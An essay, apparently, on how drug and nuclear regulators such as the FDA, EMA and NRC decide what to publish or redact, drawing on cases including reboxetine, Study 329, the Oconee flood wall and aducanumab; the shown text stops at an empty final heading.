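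Herder, Morten and Doshi (2020) argued in *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* that the new format would hide disagreement and lose detail. The separate reviews often contained full sets of outcomes and side effects, parallel analyses by the company and the agency, and each reviewer's view on whether to approve the drug. Two of the three had organised a public comment that made similar points, and 54 academics and researchers signed it.

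The critics objected on legal grounds that Congress had assumed in 2007 that individual reviews would exist. The duty to publish staff documents and the ban on altering a finished review don't help if nobody writes individual reviews. Nobody wrote them for the first integrated review, which covered the HIV drug Dovato in 2019. The critics also thought an integrated review that played down dissent could break the law, though no court had ruled on this when they wrote.

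The FDA gave practical reasons for the change. Its description of the new process says that the old reviews repeated a lot of material and did little to make the disciplines work together. Reviewers had asked to spend more time thinking about safety and efficacy and less on formatting. The catalogue entry for *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration—Reply* (Doshi, Morten and Herder, 2020) quotes a letter in which the agency denied that the change circumvents its duty to prepare and disclose individual reviews.

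RAPS's *Academics and researchers raise concerns with FDA* reports that BIO, an industry group, considered the FDA's template an improvement, while Flatiron Health, a health technology company, worried that the shorter document had lost useful content. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s New ‘Integrated’ Review Process Starts To Win Over Skeptics* reports that the FDA later modified the template after hearing from reviewers and companies.

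The complaint about repetition is fair, and Herder and colleagues concede that the volume of the old reviews sometimes made safety information hard to find. They would have kept the individual reviews and added better summaries. That would have served researchers well, but reviewers would still have had to do the duplicate work the FDA wanted to cut.

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 of the old packages, for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. It found that 42 of them (24%) disclosed a disagreement among staff, and that in 6.9% of the 174 the dispute was over whether to approve the drug at all, as TechTarget reports.

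Someone could now repeat the count on integrated reviews. A sharp fall would support the critics, though not conclusively, because reviewers who work together may settle more of their differences. The harder problem is that a reader can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or left out an argument.

### Reboxetine

Two disputes show what outsiders have found when they saw more of a company's files. The first concerned reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sold in Europe. Disabled World's *Benefit of Reboxetine Antidepressant not Proven* reports that the German institute IQWiG couldn't complete its evaluation until the manufacturers of reboxetine and another antidepressant disclosed data they had withheld. In November 2009, IQWiG concluded that there was no scientific proof of benefit from reboxetine.

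IQWiG needed the company's clinical study reports, and it later published some of them. IQWiG's *Comparison of Placebo and Three Fixed Doses of Reboxetine* (1999) is the company's final report on one trial. Another report, Pharmacia & Upjohn's *Studie 047* (2000), opens with a notice that recipients must keep its contents confidential.

*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) pooled 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. In the full data, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than patients on placebo (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.51), and they did worse than patients on SSRIs, a more common class of antidepressants. The published trials overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

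European regulators then reviewed the drug themselves and disagreed. *Reboxetine review of benefits and risks*, from the British medicines regulator MHRA, reports that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. Drug Safety Update's *Reboxetine* (2011) adds that it had a greater effect in people with more severe depression. According to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*, Pfizer also maintained that the drug worked and said the company disclosed its trial results to regulators worldwide.

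So the study reports overturned the picture in the journals, but they didn't bring the experts to one view of the drug.

### Study 329

Resolving the second dispute required more detailed records. SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 young people with depression. A 2001 journal article presented the drug as safe and effective for them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a ghostwriter at a medical communications company drafted the article from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from the named authors. GSK sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use regulators had not approved. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

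A later team reanalysed the trial under the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team had the original case report forms for 34% of the 275 participants. They used the forms to check how the company had labelled each side effect, and found that it had used mild terms for mood changes in some cases they thought should have been labelled "suicidality". They concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

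A clinical study report might not have been enough to correct those labels. Its tables count side effects under categories the company has already chosen, so a reader can add up the numbers correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### How often it happens

Nobody can calculate from Tamiflu, reboxetine and Study 329 how often a full file reverses the published account. People heard about these files because somebody fought for them and found something. A team that gets a file and finds that it matches the published account has much less to write about, so the number of uneventful checks is unknown. Files that no outsider has opened may also contain reversals, which would bias the count in the other direction.

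The famous cases are also weaker evidence against regulators than they seem. Each overturned claims in the medical literature. For Tamiflu, the main doubt was already on the American label. National agencies, not EMA, had licensed reboxetine, so there was no EPAR to contradict. No regulator had endorsed paroxetine for the adolescents in Study 329.

To measure how often public assessments leave out information that would change a reader's conclusions, researchers would need to start with a random sample of approved medicines. One team would read only the public assessment of each medicine, estimate its benefits and harms, and record how confident it was in each estimate. A second team would do the same using the unredacted file. The researchers would decide beforehand how large a difference between the teams' answers counts as a changed conclusion.

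They would also need a third team to read the same public assessments as the first, because experts disagree even when they have the same evidence, as they did over reboxetine. If the two teams with the public text disagreed about 10 medicines in 100, and the teams with different documents disagreed about 15, what the public text left out could explain only about five of the differences. Someone would have to trace each of those to a particular omission or redaction.

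The sample needn't be very large. If the researchers found no material omissions in 100 medicines, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 4%. If they found five, it would run from about 2% to 11%. For a smaller group of medicines, the team with the file should also check case report forms, or it would miss mislabelled side effects like those in Study 329.

It would be easiest to start with EMA's published clinical reports, but these are also redacted, so an agency would eventually have to let the researchers read the full versions. Even the full versions don't contain all the evidence. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency*, an analysis of anaemia drugs in cancer patients, found that such reports can reduce reporting bias, but that EMA had received them for only a fraction of the trials.

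## How much really has to be withheld?

Some of what regulators leave out of public documents would do harm if published. Finding out how much requires comparing what a company wanted to delete with what it could justify deleting. EMA made this comparison for the first year of Policy 0070, its scheme for publishing clinical reports.

### What companies asked EMA to delete

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 procedures for 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 redactions on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and EMA accepted 24% of them. EMA counted each proposed redaction once per document, however often the passage appeared there.

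| | Published in the first year | With commercial deletions proposed | With commercial deletions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | Not reported | 134 |

The accepted deletions affected about one page in 10,000. EMA most often refused proposals because the company hadn't justified its claim well enough. About half of the 345 rejected proposals concerned information that was already public, which suggests companies often didn't check before asking.

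Of the 109 proposed redactions EMA accepted, 39 concerned the exact composition of the product, 24 the details of laboratory methods and 18 the company's plans for future development. Most of these are easy to defend. In five cases, EMA also let companies delete the amount they paid trial volunteers. That is harder to defend, because someone judging the ethics of a trial might want to know the amount.

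The pattern held during the pandemic. Quigley's *Transparency on Clinical Data* reports that companies proposed commercial deletions in 7 of 46 procedures for COVID-19 medicines, and that EMA accepted some of them in 3. The share of pages affected was again 0.01%.

These figures are strong evidence that companies ask for more than they can justify, and that clinical reports contain few commercial secrets. They don't apply to the whole dossier, because Policy 0070 doesn't cover the manufacturing section, where a company keeps most of its trade secrets. The acceptance rate also depends on how strict EMA was, so it can't show whether EMA ever released something that later hurt a company.

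### The larger deletions protect patients' privacy

The figure of one page in 10,000 excludes what companies removed to protect patients, which was far more. A case narrative describes what happened to one patient, often someone who died or suffered a serious side effect. According to EMA, companies blacked out all the narratives in 27 of the 54 procedures and parts of them in another 11. The other 16 had no narratives or no details that could identify a patient.

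Companies also disagreed about whether to remove side effects. Of the 43 procedures with identifiable patients, companies removed side effects throughout the study reports in 11 and removed none in 10. Rare diseases, which make patients easier to recognise, explain only part of this difference, since eight of the 11 concerned neither a rare disease nor a copy of an existing medicine. Most companies assessed the risk of identification in words. Companies calculated a probability and compared it with EMA's recommended ceiling of 0.09 in only four procedures.

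These deletions matter more to an outside analyst than the commercial ones. The team that reanalysed Study 329 checked how the company had labelled patients' side effects, which a reader can't do without the patient narratives.

Nobody reported identifying a patient during the first year. This is only mildly reassuring, because users of the website promise not to try, and someone who broke that promise would be unlikely to tell EMA. In one case, the black bars used for redaction were transparent. A member of the public noticed the next day, and EMA took the documents down within hours and judged the risk to patients negligible.

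Researchers who get data directly from companies also find that companies differ widely in how much they withhold. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* examined data from 70 trials and found that companies had removed some information on side effects from 12. But two companies, each asked for more than five trials, supplied all of them with no key outcome redacted. Their trials may have been easier to anonymise, but their example puts some pressure on companies that redacted more to explain why.

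### What happens when officials check less

Sponsors redact more freely when no official checks each deletion. In Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche's *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked for industry protocols that a Danish research ethics committee had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. They received 17 redacted protocols and nine unredacted ones. As the researchers explained in The BMJ's *Re*, the ethics committees had read the full protocols but let companies black out large parts before the researchers received them.

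The deletions were heaviest in the sections a critic would most want to read, including those on how the company would analyse the data and detect side effects. Gøtzsche called the protocols "rather useless" for judging the ethics of the trials or finding discrepancies with later articles, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed* (2018). He and his colleagues could not identify a legitimate reason for the redactions. They were long-standing critics of the industry, their sample was small, and they couldn't read the deleted text, but a plan for handling missing data is rarely a trade secret.

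Medical journals often publish a trial's protocol with the article. In *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols (RAPTURE)*, Bomze, Goldstein and Meirson examined 268 protocols from large trials in leading journals. The share with redactions rose from zero in 2010 to 60.8% in 2021. The paper is partly a joke, since it estimates when companies will have blacked out everything, but the count is serious. Commercial redactions appeared in only 1.5% of the documents from EMA's first year of publication. The two collections differ, and the journal protocols may also contain privacy redactions, but differences between the documents are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

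The EU's portal for clinical trials, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), has a similar weakness. Sponsors use it to apply to run trials, and the public can read many of the documents. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* notes that the governing regulation allows an exception for commercially confidential information without defining it, so EMA supplied a definition in guidance. Pink Sheet's *EU Regulators May Check Redactions In CTIS Documents To Boost Trial Transparency* (2023) reported that regulators might check what sponsors had removed. A later Pink Sheet article, *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals*, describes whole pages blacked out and concern that national authorities weren't pushing back.

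### Prescrire's dispute with EMA

In May 2022 Prescrire accused EMA of retreating from its promises of openness and called for an official inquiry. It complained of slow answers, refusals, and documents with as much as 90% of the text blacked out, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Report Admonishes EMA Efforts to Reform Trial Transparency* (2022).

Prescrire (2022) published the reply from Emer Cooke, EMA's executive director, with its own comments. Cooke warned against judging redactions by how large they looked in isolated cases, and cited a figure of one page in 10,000. She said protecting patients' identities could account for more.

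Prescrire answered that it accepted the need to protect patients but objected to losing the nature and frequency of side effects and the number of people who had taken the drug. Cooke's figure doesn't rebut that complaint, because it counts only commercial deletions in the reports EMA publishes on its own initiative. Prescrire had been requesting other documents, including the periodic safety reports that companies file after a drug goes on sale.

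The number of people exposed to a drug has both commercial and medical value. It reveals roughly how much the company sells, and in Policy 0070's first year EMA twice let companies delete exposure figures for individual countries. But without the total number exposed, a doctor who reads that 40 patients suffered liver damage can't tell whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million. EMA could often meet both needs by releasing the total and withholding the breakdown by country.

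They also argued about delay. EMA handles one request at a time from each requester, so a long document can hold up an organisation's other requests. Cooke pointed out that the European Ombudsman had found this queue fair in 2019. Prescrire replied that its requests now waited for many months, and that it couldn't complain to the Ombudsman about a refusal because EMA hadn't formally refused anything. For a bulletin that warns doctors about side effects, a long enough delay can be as damaging as redaction.

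### Evidence of commercial loss

EMA doesn't mention any company that lost sales or a market because of the agency's first year of releases. But EMA counted deletions and readers in its report and didn't track what happened to the companies afterwards, so the lack of reported losses proves little.

Rivals were reading the documents. In a voluntary survey of the website's users, 62% of the 131 respondents had ties to the pharmaceutical industry, and one from a small company gave "competitor review" as a reason. But a company can learn from a rival's documents without taking its customers. In the Translarna case, PTC feared more specifically that someone would file its trial report with a foreign regulator to get a copy of the drug approved. If that happened, the regulator would have a record of it.

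### What the NRC withdrew after 2001

Security is a harder subject, because one mistaken release could contribute to many deaths. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC took its website offline and restored it in stages, leaving out material that staff thought might help an attacker. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another review. It then restored routine licensing papers but continued to withhold material such as detailed plant drawings.

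The NRC sorts what it withholds into three main categories:

- classified information, which only people with a security clearance may read
- safeguards information, mostly about how a plant protects itself against attack or theft, which has its own legal protection
- sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information, a broad category that includes trade secrets, personal details and "security-related information".

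Staff have the most discretion over security-related information. A 2004 NRC paper told them to withhold information they could reasonably expect to be useful to an adversary. Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the agency, quoted it at length in an email to colleagues, *Guidance on Providing OUO to Congress* (2012). The paper acknowledged that staff would rely largely on judgement in their assessments unless they had a more detailed study. It also advised a "realistic view" of how much security secrecy adds, and said it might sometimes be better to assume the information was public and improve the site's protection accordingly.

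### The flood risk at Oconee

Duke Energy operates three reactors at Oconee Nuclear Station in South Carolina, 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. In 2005 an NRC inspector noticed that Duke had left an opening in a flood wall for almost two years. While defending his finding against Duke's objections, he came across documents suggesting that the wall was too low to hold back the flood if the dam failed. The NRC published its 2006 inspection report and letters on the subject.

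From 2007, when its headquarters became involved, the NRC marked the correspondence as security-related and withheld it. Criscione described an August 2008 letter that asked Duke about the danger from the dam and contained the word "security" only in its marking.

In July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima, NRC staff completed a report on dams upstream of American reactors. The agency published a heavily redacted version in March 2012 and said the report had found no immediate safety concerns. Criscione thought the deletions gave the public much less information without making the plant safer. The table lists his examples and the competing uses of each.

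| Deleted from the report | Use to an attacker | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated chance of the dam failing | Little, because the estimate covered natural causes and construction faults and left out sabotage | Shows how serious the risk is and how urgently the NRC should act |
| Duke's estimate of how quickly the reactors would melt after a dam failure | Might confirm that the dam was worth attacking | Shows how long operators would have to respond |
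| Anything showing how close a dam is to a plant | Almost none, since it is on any map | Helps readers see which plants are at risk |

Richard Perkins, the report's lead author, went further. In September 2012 he told the NRC's inspector general that the agency might have been hiding the information to avoid embarrassment, because the deleted passages showed how long it had known about the problem without properly acting on it. *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* (HuffPost, 2012) reported his letter. The letter doesn't prove the motive, but the timetable makes his suspicion reasonable. According to Criscione, the NRC told Duke in 2010 to have adequate flood protection by November 2011, but by September 2012 the deadline was 2016.

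Criscione also wrote to the NRC's chairman, arguing in *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station* (2012) that safety and security need different remedies. An owner responds to a safety problem by building a higher wall and to a security threat by posting guards. If the dam was an attractive target, the government should have protected it years earlier. Withholding the description of the flood neither raised the wall nor guarded the dam.

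Criscione admitted that he had no training in judging threats to dams and that colleagues disagreed with him. He wanted the NRC to commission a proper security assessment whenever staff withheld information about an important safety problem on their own judgement. He had found no sign that anyone had done one for the dam.

### How the NRC answered

An NRC spokesman told HuffPost that the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees hydroelectric dams. But an unnamed NRC engineer said that Homeland Security had agreed to release the report without redactions. If true, this would weaken the NRC's position considerably, but it rests on one anonymous source.

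The NRC gave its fullest reply in April 2013, after Criscione appealed against deletions in another document about the dam. It said the text could help terrorists or saboteurs and was therefore exempt from release as information that could endanger lives. It noted that courts had let agencies withhold maps of the areas a broken dam would flood. It released some further passages and withheld the rest.

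The NRC's argument is better than its critics acknowledged. A broken dam floods the same places whether an earthquake or a bomb broke it, so an analysis of natural failures can help someone choose a target. But the courts have held only that an agency may withhold some information of this kind. The NRC didn't explain what an attacker could learn from these passages but not from the redacted report, a map and the news from Fukushima.

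Greenpeace obtained the unredacted report in October 2012 and shared it with HuffPost. Duke maintained that the plant was safe. In June 2015 the NRC released large batches of correspondence about the dam in full (NRC, 2015).

Some of that openness didn't last. Beyond Nuclear and Sierra Club (2024), which opposed the renewal of Oconee's licences, told the licensing board that the NRC had withdrawn documents it had previously released, including a 2011 safety evaluation it had disclosed in full in 2015. The NRC was now treating parts of these records as critical electric infrastructure information, a category that FERC administers.

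In August 2024, FERC officials designated a set of 12 combined Oconee documents as CEII. They ticked boxes on the NRC's *CEII Designation Form* to say that the marked information could be useful in planning an attack and wasn't publicly available. The opponents said some of the information the NRC wanted to restrict had been public for more than ten years. If that included the marked information, the officials were wrong to tick the second box. The NRC also redacted its transcript of a public meeting, *Public Meeting to Receive Comments* (2024), although anyone on the call could have heard the deleted words.

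NRC (2024) said in a reply to a records request that it must withhold information that FERC has designated. A designation lasts five years, and FERC can renew it. Officials recommended secrecy on the Oconee form for as long as the project operates.

### Details that enable harm and findings that harm is possible

Much of the Oconee dispute depends on the difference between information that would help someone cause a disaster and information showing that one could happen. The NRC's markings don't separate the two. The first kind includes the weakest point in a dam or the times when guards change shift, and the second includes a finding that a flood wall is too low. Residents need the second kind to judge whether a regulator is doing its job, but they rarely need the first.

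It isn't always clear what to withhold. A flood map helps residents plan an escape, but it also helps an attacker estimate casualties. Publishing a finding can also be dangerous for a while if it draws attention to a weakness that the owner could soon repair. That is a good reason to delay publication until a fixed date, but not to withhold the finding for years while the repair deadline keeps moving, because publicity is one of the few things that might speed up the repair.

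An agency can often separate safety information from information that would help an attacker, even when both appear in the same passage. In Duke's case, the regulator could have published that the flood wall was inadequate, how likely the dam was to fail and when Duke had to fix the problem, while leaving out any analysis of how someone might break the dam.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

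Researchers could use the suspension of Policy 0070 to measure commercial harm, because companies didn't choose whether EMA assessed their medicines before or during it. They could compare how soon rivals won approval for copies of the medicines in each group in countries without data exclusivity, and ask regulators there whether the applications contained reports from EMA's website. They would have to leave out COVID-19 medicines and account for reports that EMA released on request or that Health Canada published. If copies of the medicines with published reports were approved no sooner than copies of the others, PTC's argument would be much weaker.

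To test whether deletions protect security, an agency could give the redacted document to one group of specialists and the full one to another, and ask each to plan an attack under secure conditions. Assessors who didn't know which version each group had read would then rate the plans. If the plans based on the full document were no better, the deletions would have little justification. If they were better, the assessors could identify which deleted passages had helped, and the agency could restore the rest. The lack of an attack on the Jocassee Dam since the 2012 leak is much weaker evidence, because attacks on dams are so rare that there would probably have been none anyway.

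## Publication before the decision or after it

European medicines regulators publish their reasons after the decision. This protects unfinished work, but a critic who finds a mistake must then persuade officials to reverse their decision. In the United States, the FDA's drug advisory committees and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, discuss part of the case in public before the agency decides. Since 2025 the government has used the FDA committees less and has moved to narrow the reactor committee's work.

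### How a drug advisory committee works

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of outside medical and scientific experts, joined by representatives of patients, the community and industry. The agency may call a meeting at any stage of a review, typically when it has questions about a drug's safety or the data behind it. The division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to call one, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. If the FDA approves a new drug without consulting a committee, it must give a written summary of its reasons, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

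Before the meeting, the company and the agency's staff normally each write a briefing paper on the evidence. Members get the papers weeks ahead, while the public generally gets them about two business days before the meeting. The FDA removes trade secrets and other information exempt from disclosure, and it encourages companies to write papers that need no redactions. For most readers, the short notice is a bigger obstacle than the redactions, because two days is little time to check a statistical analysis.

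At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff present their cases, and members question both. Anyone may ask to speak in a public session, which usually lasts at least an hour. Members then vote on the agency's questions and explain their votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

The law requires FDA advisory committee meetings to be open except in unusual circumstances. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) report that, of 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021, only two were closed meetings whose topics they couldn't identify. They add that the meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential.

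### The dissent on aducanumab

In March 2019, Biogen stopped the two main trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an early analysis predicted that both would fail. A later analysis with more data suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22% compared with placebo in one trial, but it showed no benefit in the other. The FDA had to decide whether the successful trial was convincing on its own.

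The FDA and Biogen, unusually, wrote a joint briefing paper for the committee meeting of 6 November 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers wrote enthusiastically about the drug, but the paper also included a review by an FDA statistician, Tristan Massie, who concluded that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that it worked. If the FDA had published only its approval package, outsiders would have learned of his dissent seven months later, after the drug was on the market.

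Ten of the 11 voting members sided against the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and several committee members resigned.

By then the FDA had changed its argument. It granted accelerated approval because aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and officials considered this reasonably likely to help patients. In November they had told the committee that they weren't using amyloid to predict benefit. The committee had therefore discussed the earlier argument in public but never voted on the one the FDA used to approve the drug.

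Early publication didn't stop the approval, but it gave doctors and insurers a detailed critique before they had to decide whether to use the drug or pay for it. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, restricted coverage largely to patients in trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. EMA's committee reached the same conclusion as the American panel without a public meeting, recommending against approval in December 2021.

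The FDA answered its advisers in the medical review it released after approval. Researchers quoted in Endpoints News' *Where did all the FDA adcomms go?* proposed the review's "response and rebuttal" section as a model for every decision that goes against an advisory committee's vote. This improvement would take little extra work, since the staff must already have reasons for disagreeing. It would work even better if the FDA took any new argument back to the committee before acting on it.

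### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues could compare 298 votes with the FDA's later decisions, and found that they agreed in 262 cases (88%). One of the researchers, Aaron Kesselheim, had resigned from the aducanumab committee in protest, but the counts come from public records that anyone can check. For first approvals of new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on when the comparison is made.

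| | Committee voted for approval | Committee voted against |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's position matched the vote after one year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| FDA's position matched the vote by November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Median time from vote to approval, for drugs approved | 74 days | 700 days |

The FDA eventually approved 20 drugs after its advisers had voted against them. Many of the companies came back years later, when they may have had new evidence, so the agency was not simply overruling its advisers. But it rarely asked a committee to review a drug again. It held second votes on only eight drugs and approved all eight, including six that had lost the first vote and won the second.

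The FDA's frequent agreement with its advisory committees doesn't show that they change its decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, that the advisers may predict its decision, or that it may organise meetings to favour the answer it wants. The median time from a positive vote to approval was 74 days, which suggests that many meetings happen late, when the staff have done most of their work and may have largely made up their minds.

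### The decline in meetings

The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell even further, from 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011 to 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021, according to Public Citizen. The pandemic can't explain most of this, because the decline began years earlier and committees could meet online.

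The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, all in the earlier part of the year, and went against the vote after three of them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* takes these figures from the investment bank Jefferies, which put the rate of disagreement at 16% for 2020 to 2024. The FDA approved two of the three drugs after negative votes and rejected the third after a positive one. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend in disagreement. Jefferies counts only five meetings in 2020, while Daval and colleagues count 18, so Jefferies must be using a narrower definition, and the two series are not comparable.

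George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he wanted to end committee meetings on individual drugs. The agency had begun publishing its rejection letters, but these explain decisions the FDA has already made. The trade journalist McCaughan (2026) pointed out in *US FDA’s Push For Greater Transparency* that the meetings had let the agency be more open about its concerns while an application was still under review.

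The FDA still convenes its advisory committees. On 30 April 2026 it held its first advisory committee meeting on drugs in nine months, to review two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. McKenzie reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that members voted 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, and 7–1 for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer.

A public meeting doesn't ensure careful scrutiny, as an FDA panel showed in July. Its members narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before. An agency that chooses both the panel and the questions has a lot of influence over the vote, even if anyone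 can watch it.

### The letter on the Fermi reactor

Nuclear regulators had the same argument about timing in 1956, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) recount it from the AEC's internal records in *Controlling the Atom*, a history that the NRC later reprinted.

A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, which produces at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. The design was far larger than the Atomic Energy Commission's experimental breeder in Idaho, whose core had partly melted during a test in November 1955. The commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the plans in private. In a letter dated 6 June 1956, it said there wasn't enough information to give assurance that the reactor could operate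 at the site without danger to the public.

The letter became known only because Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, read its conclusions to a House subcommittee on 29 June while asking for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, demanded a copy. The AEC sent him one in July and asked him to keep it confidential, and he returned it. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

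On 1 August the commissioners voted 3–1 to grant a construction permit on the condition that the company resolve the safety problems before operating the reactor. Murray, who voted against, asked for the press release to mention the split, but the others refused.

The AEC's staff had a reasonable explanation for withholding the letter. They thought outsiders would mistake one piece of advice for a final verdict, when the staff and the committee normally kept working until both were satisfied. The letter had led the company to propose many of the tests the committee wanted. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues afterwards that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice.

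But in October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit, the AEC's commissioners learned that an official had given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June, as Mazuzan and Walker recount. The commissioners released the letter and admitted that asking the senator to keep it confidential had been a mistake. The company had been able to answer the committee's criticisms before the decision, but people living near the site couldn't use them to object.

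The unions got their hearing after the AEC had issued the permit, and the AEC refused to suspend the permit in the meantime. In 1961 the Supreme Court let it stand. Five years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, although no dangerous release reached the public. Harvey Brooks, a member of the safeguards committee, had warned in a private letter in 1956 that untested reactors produce surprises in "apparently trivial detail". Publishing his warning might have strengthened the case for building a prototype first, but nobody could have used it to predict that particular accident.

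### What Congress required, and what remains

In March 1957, Anderson introduced a bill to make licensing more open, and Congress adopted its main points that September. *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) made the safeguards committee a statutory body and required it to review every application for a power reactor. The committee's report had to be public except where security classification prevented disclosure. The law made no exception for embarrassing advice or, in this clause, for trade secrets. It also required the AEC to hold a hearing on each application.

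Reports by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards became public before its meetings did. In 1966, the committee told the AEC's chairman in a letter, *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act*, that it still held all its discussions in private. A 1972 law on federal advisory committees generally opened their meetings. The public can now attend most sessions, but the committee closes parts of meetings to discuss proprietary or security-related information. Its letters normally reach the NRC before the final licensing decision.

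President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The NRC published a rule to do so on 17 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027. It would

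- end the automatic referral of applications to renew a reactor's licence
- focus reviews on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy"
- end the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research
- remove its power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days.

Congress still requires the committee to review applications for new reactors and publish its reports, and the NRC can ask for other reviews. The larger loss is in licence renewals, where an old plant may have serious but not novel problems, and the committee would no longer routinely publish an independent letter. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change and says the rule reflects the committee's mission to advise on the safety of advanced reactors.

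### The case for waiting

Early scrutiny takes time that regulators increasingly don't have. A drug company may spend months rehearsing for a committee, and agency staff must prepare papers while finishing their reviews. Besides the 18-month limit for new reactors, the 2025 executive order gives the NRC 12 months for renewals, and the agency can lose fees if it is late, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). But the NRC estimates that its new rule would save less than $400,000 a year after discounting. That is a small sum in reactor licensing, though the estimate may not include what a delay costs the applicant.

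Publishing papers before the decision can also move markets. Biogen's shares rose by more than 40% on the day the FDA posted the aducanumab papers, then fell by more than a quarter on the first trading day after the vote. Anyone with an advance copy could have made a lot of money. But keeping everything confidential until the decision also creates inside information. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, made more than $3 million by trading on confidential news about drug reviews, and pleaded guilty in 2011. Posting the papers to everyone at the same time, preferably when markets are closed, would solve much of this problem.

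How publication affects the experts is harder to judge. In 1956 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared that good people would leave the safeguards committee if their individual views became public. The committee survived publication, but it had always issued a collective letter, which can hide disagreement. In private, Brooks said he was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would give the assurance the committee wanted, while some members were only 50% confident. In its letter, the committee wrote only that it was "impossible to say". Experts who expect publication may agree on even blander wording.

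Public votes also force complicated views into a yes or no. At the April 2026 meeting, some members dwelt on the lack of evidence that camizestrant extended life, although AstraZeneca hadn't designed the trial to settle that question. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace that a broader discussion of the trial's design would have been more useful. *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* (Sutter, 2026) reports one FDA official's complaint that some members arrive unprepared. These are good reasons to change the questions and choose members more carefully, but not to hold the discussion in private.

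Europe avoids most of these problems by keeping the scientific debate closed. EMA announces which medicines it is assessing, but the company's answers to the committee and any meetings of outside experts are private. EMA has held public hearings only on the safety of medicines already in use, starting with the epilepsy drug valproate in 2017. Privacy lets assessors change their minds without embarrassment, but a specialist who could have spotted an error in the company's analysis may not see that analysis until patients are taking the drug.

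### What would settle the question

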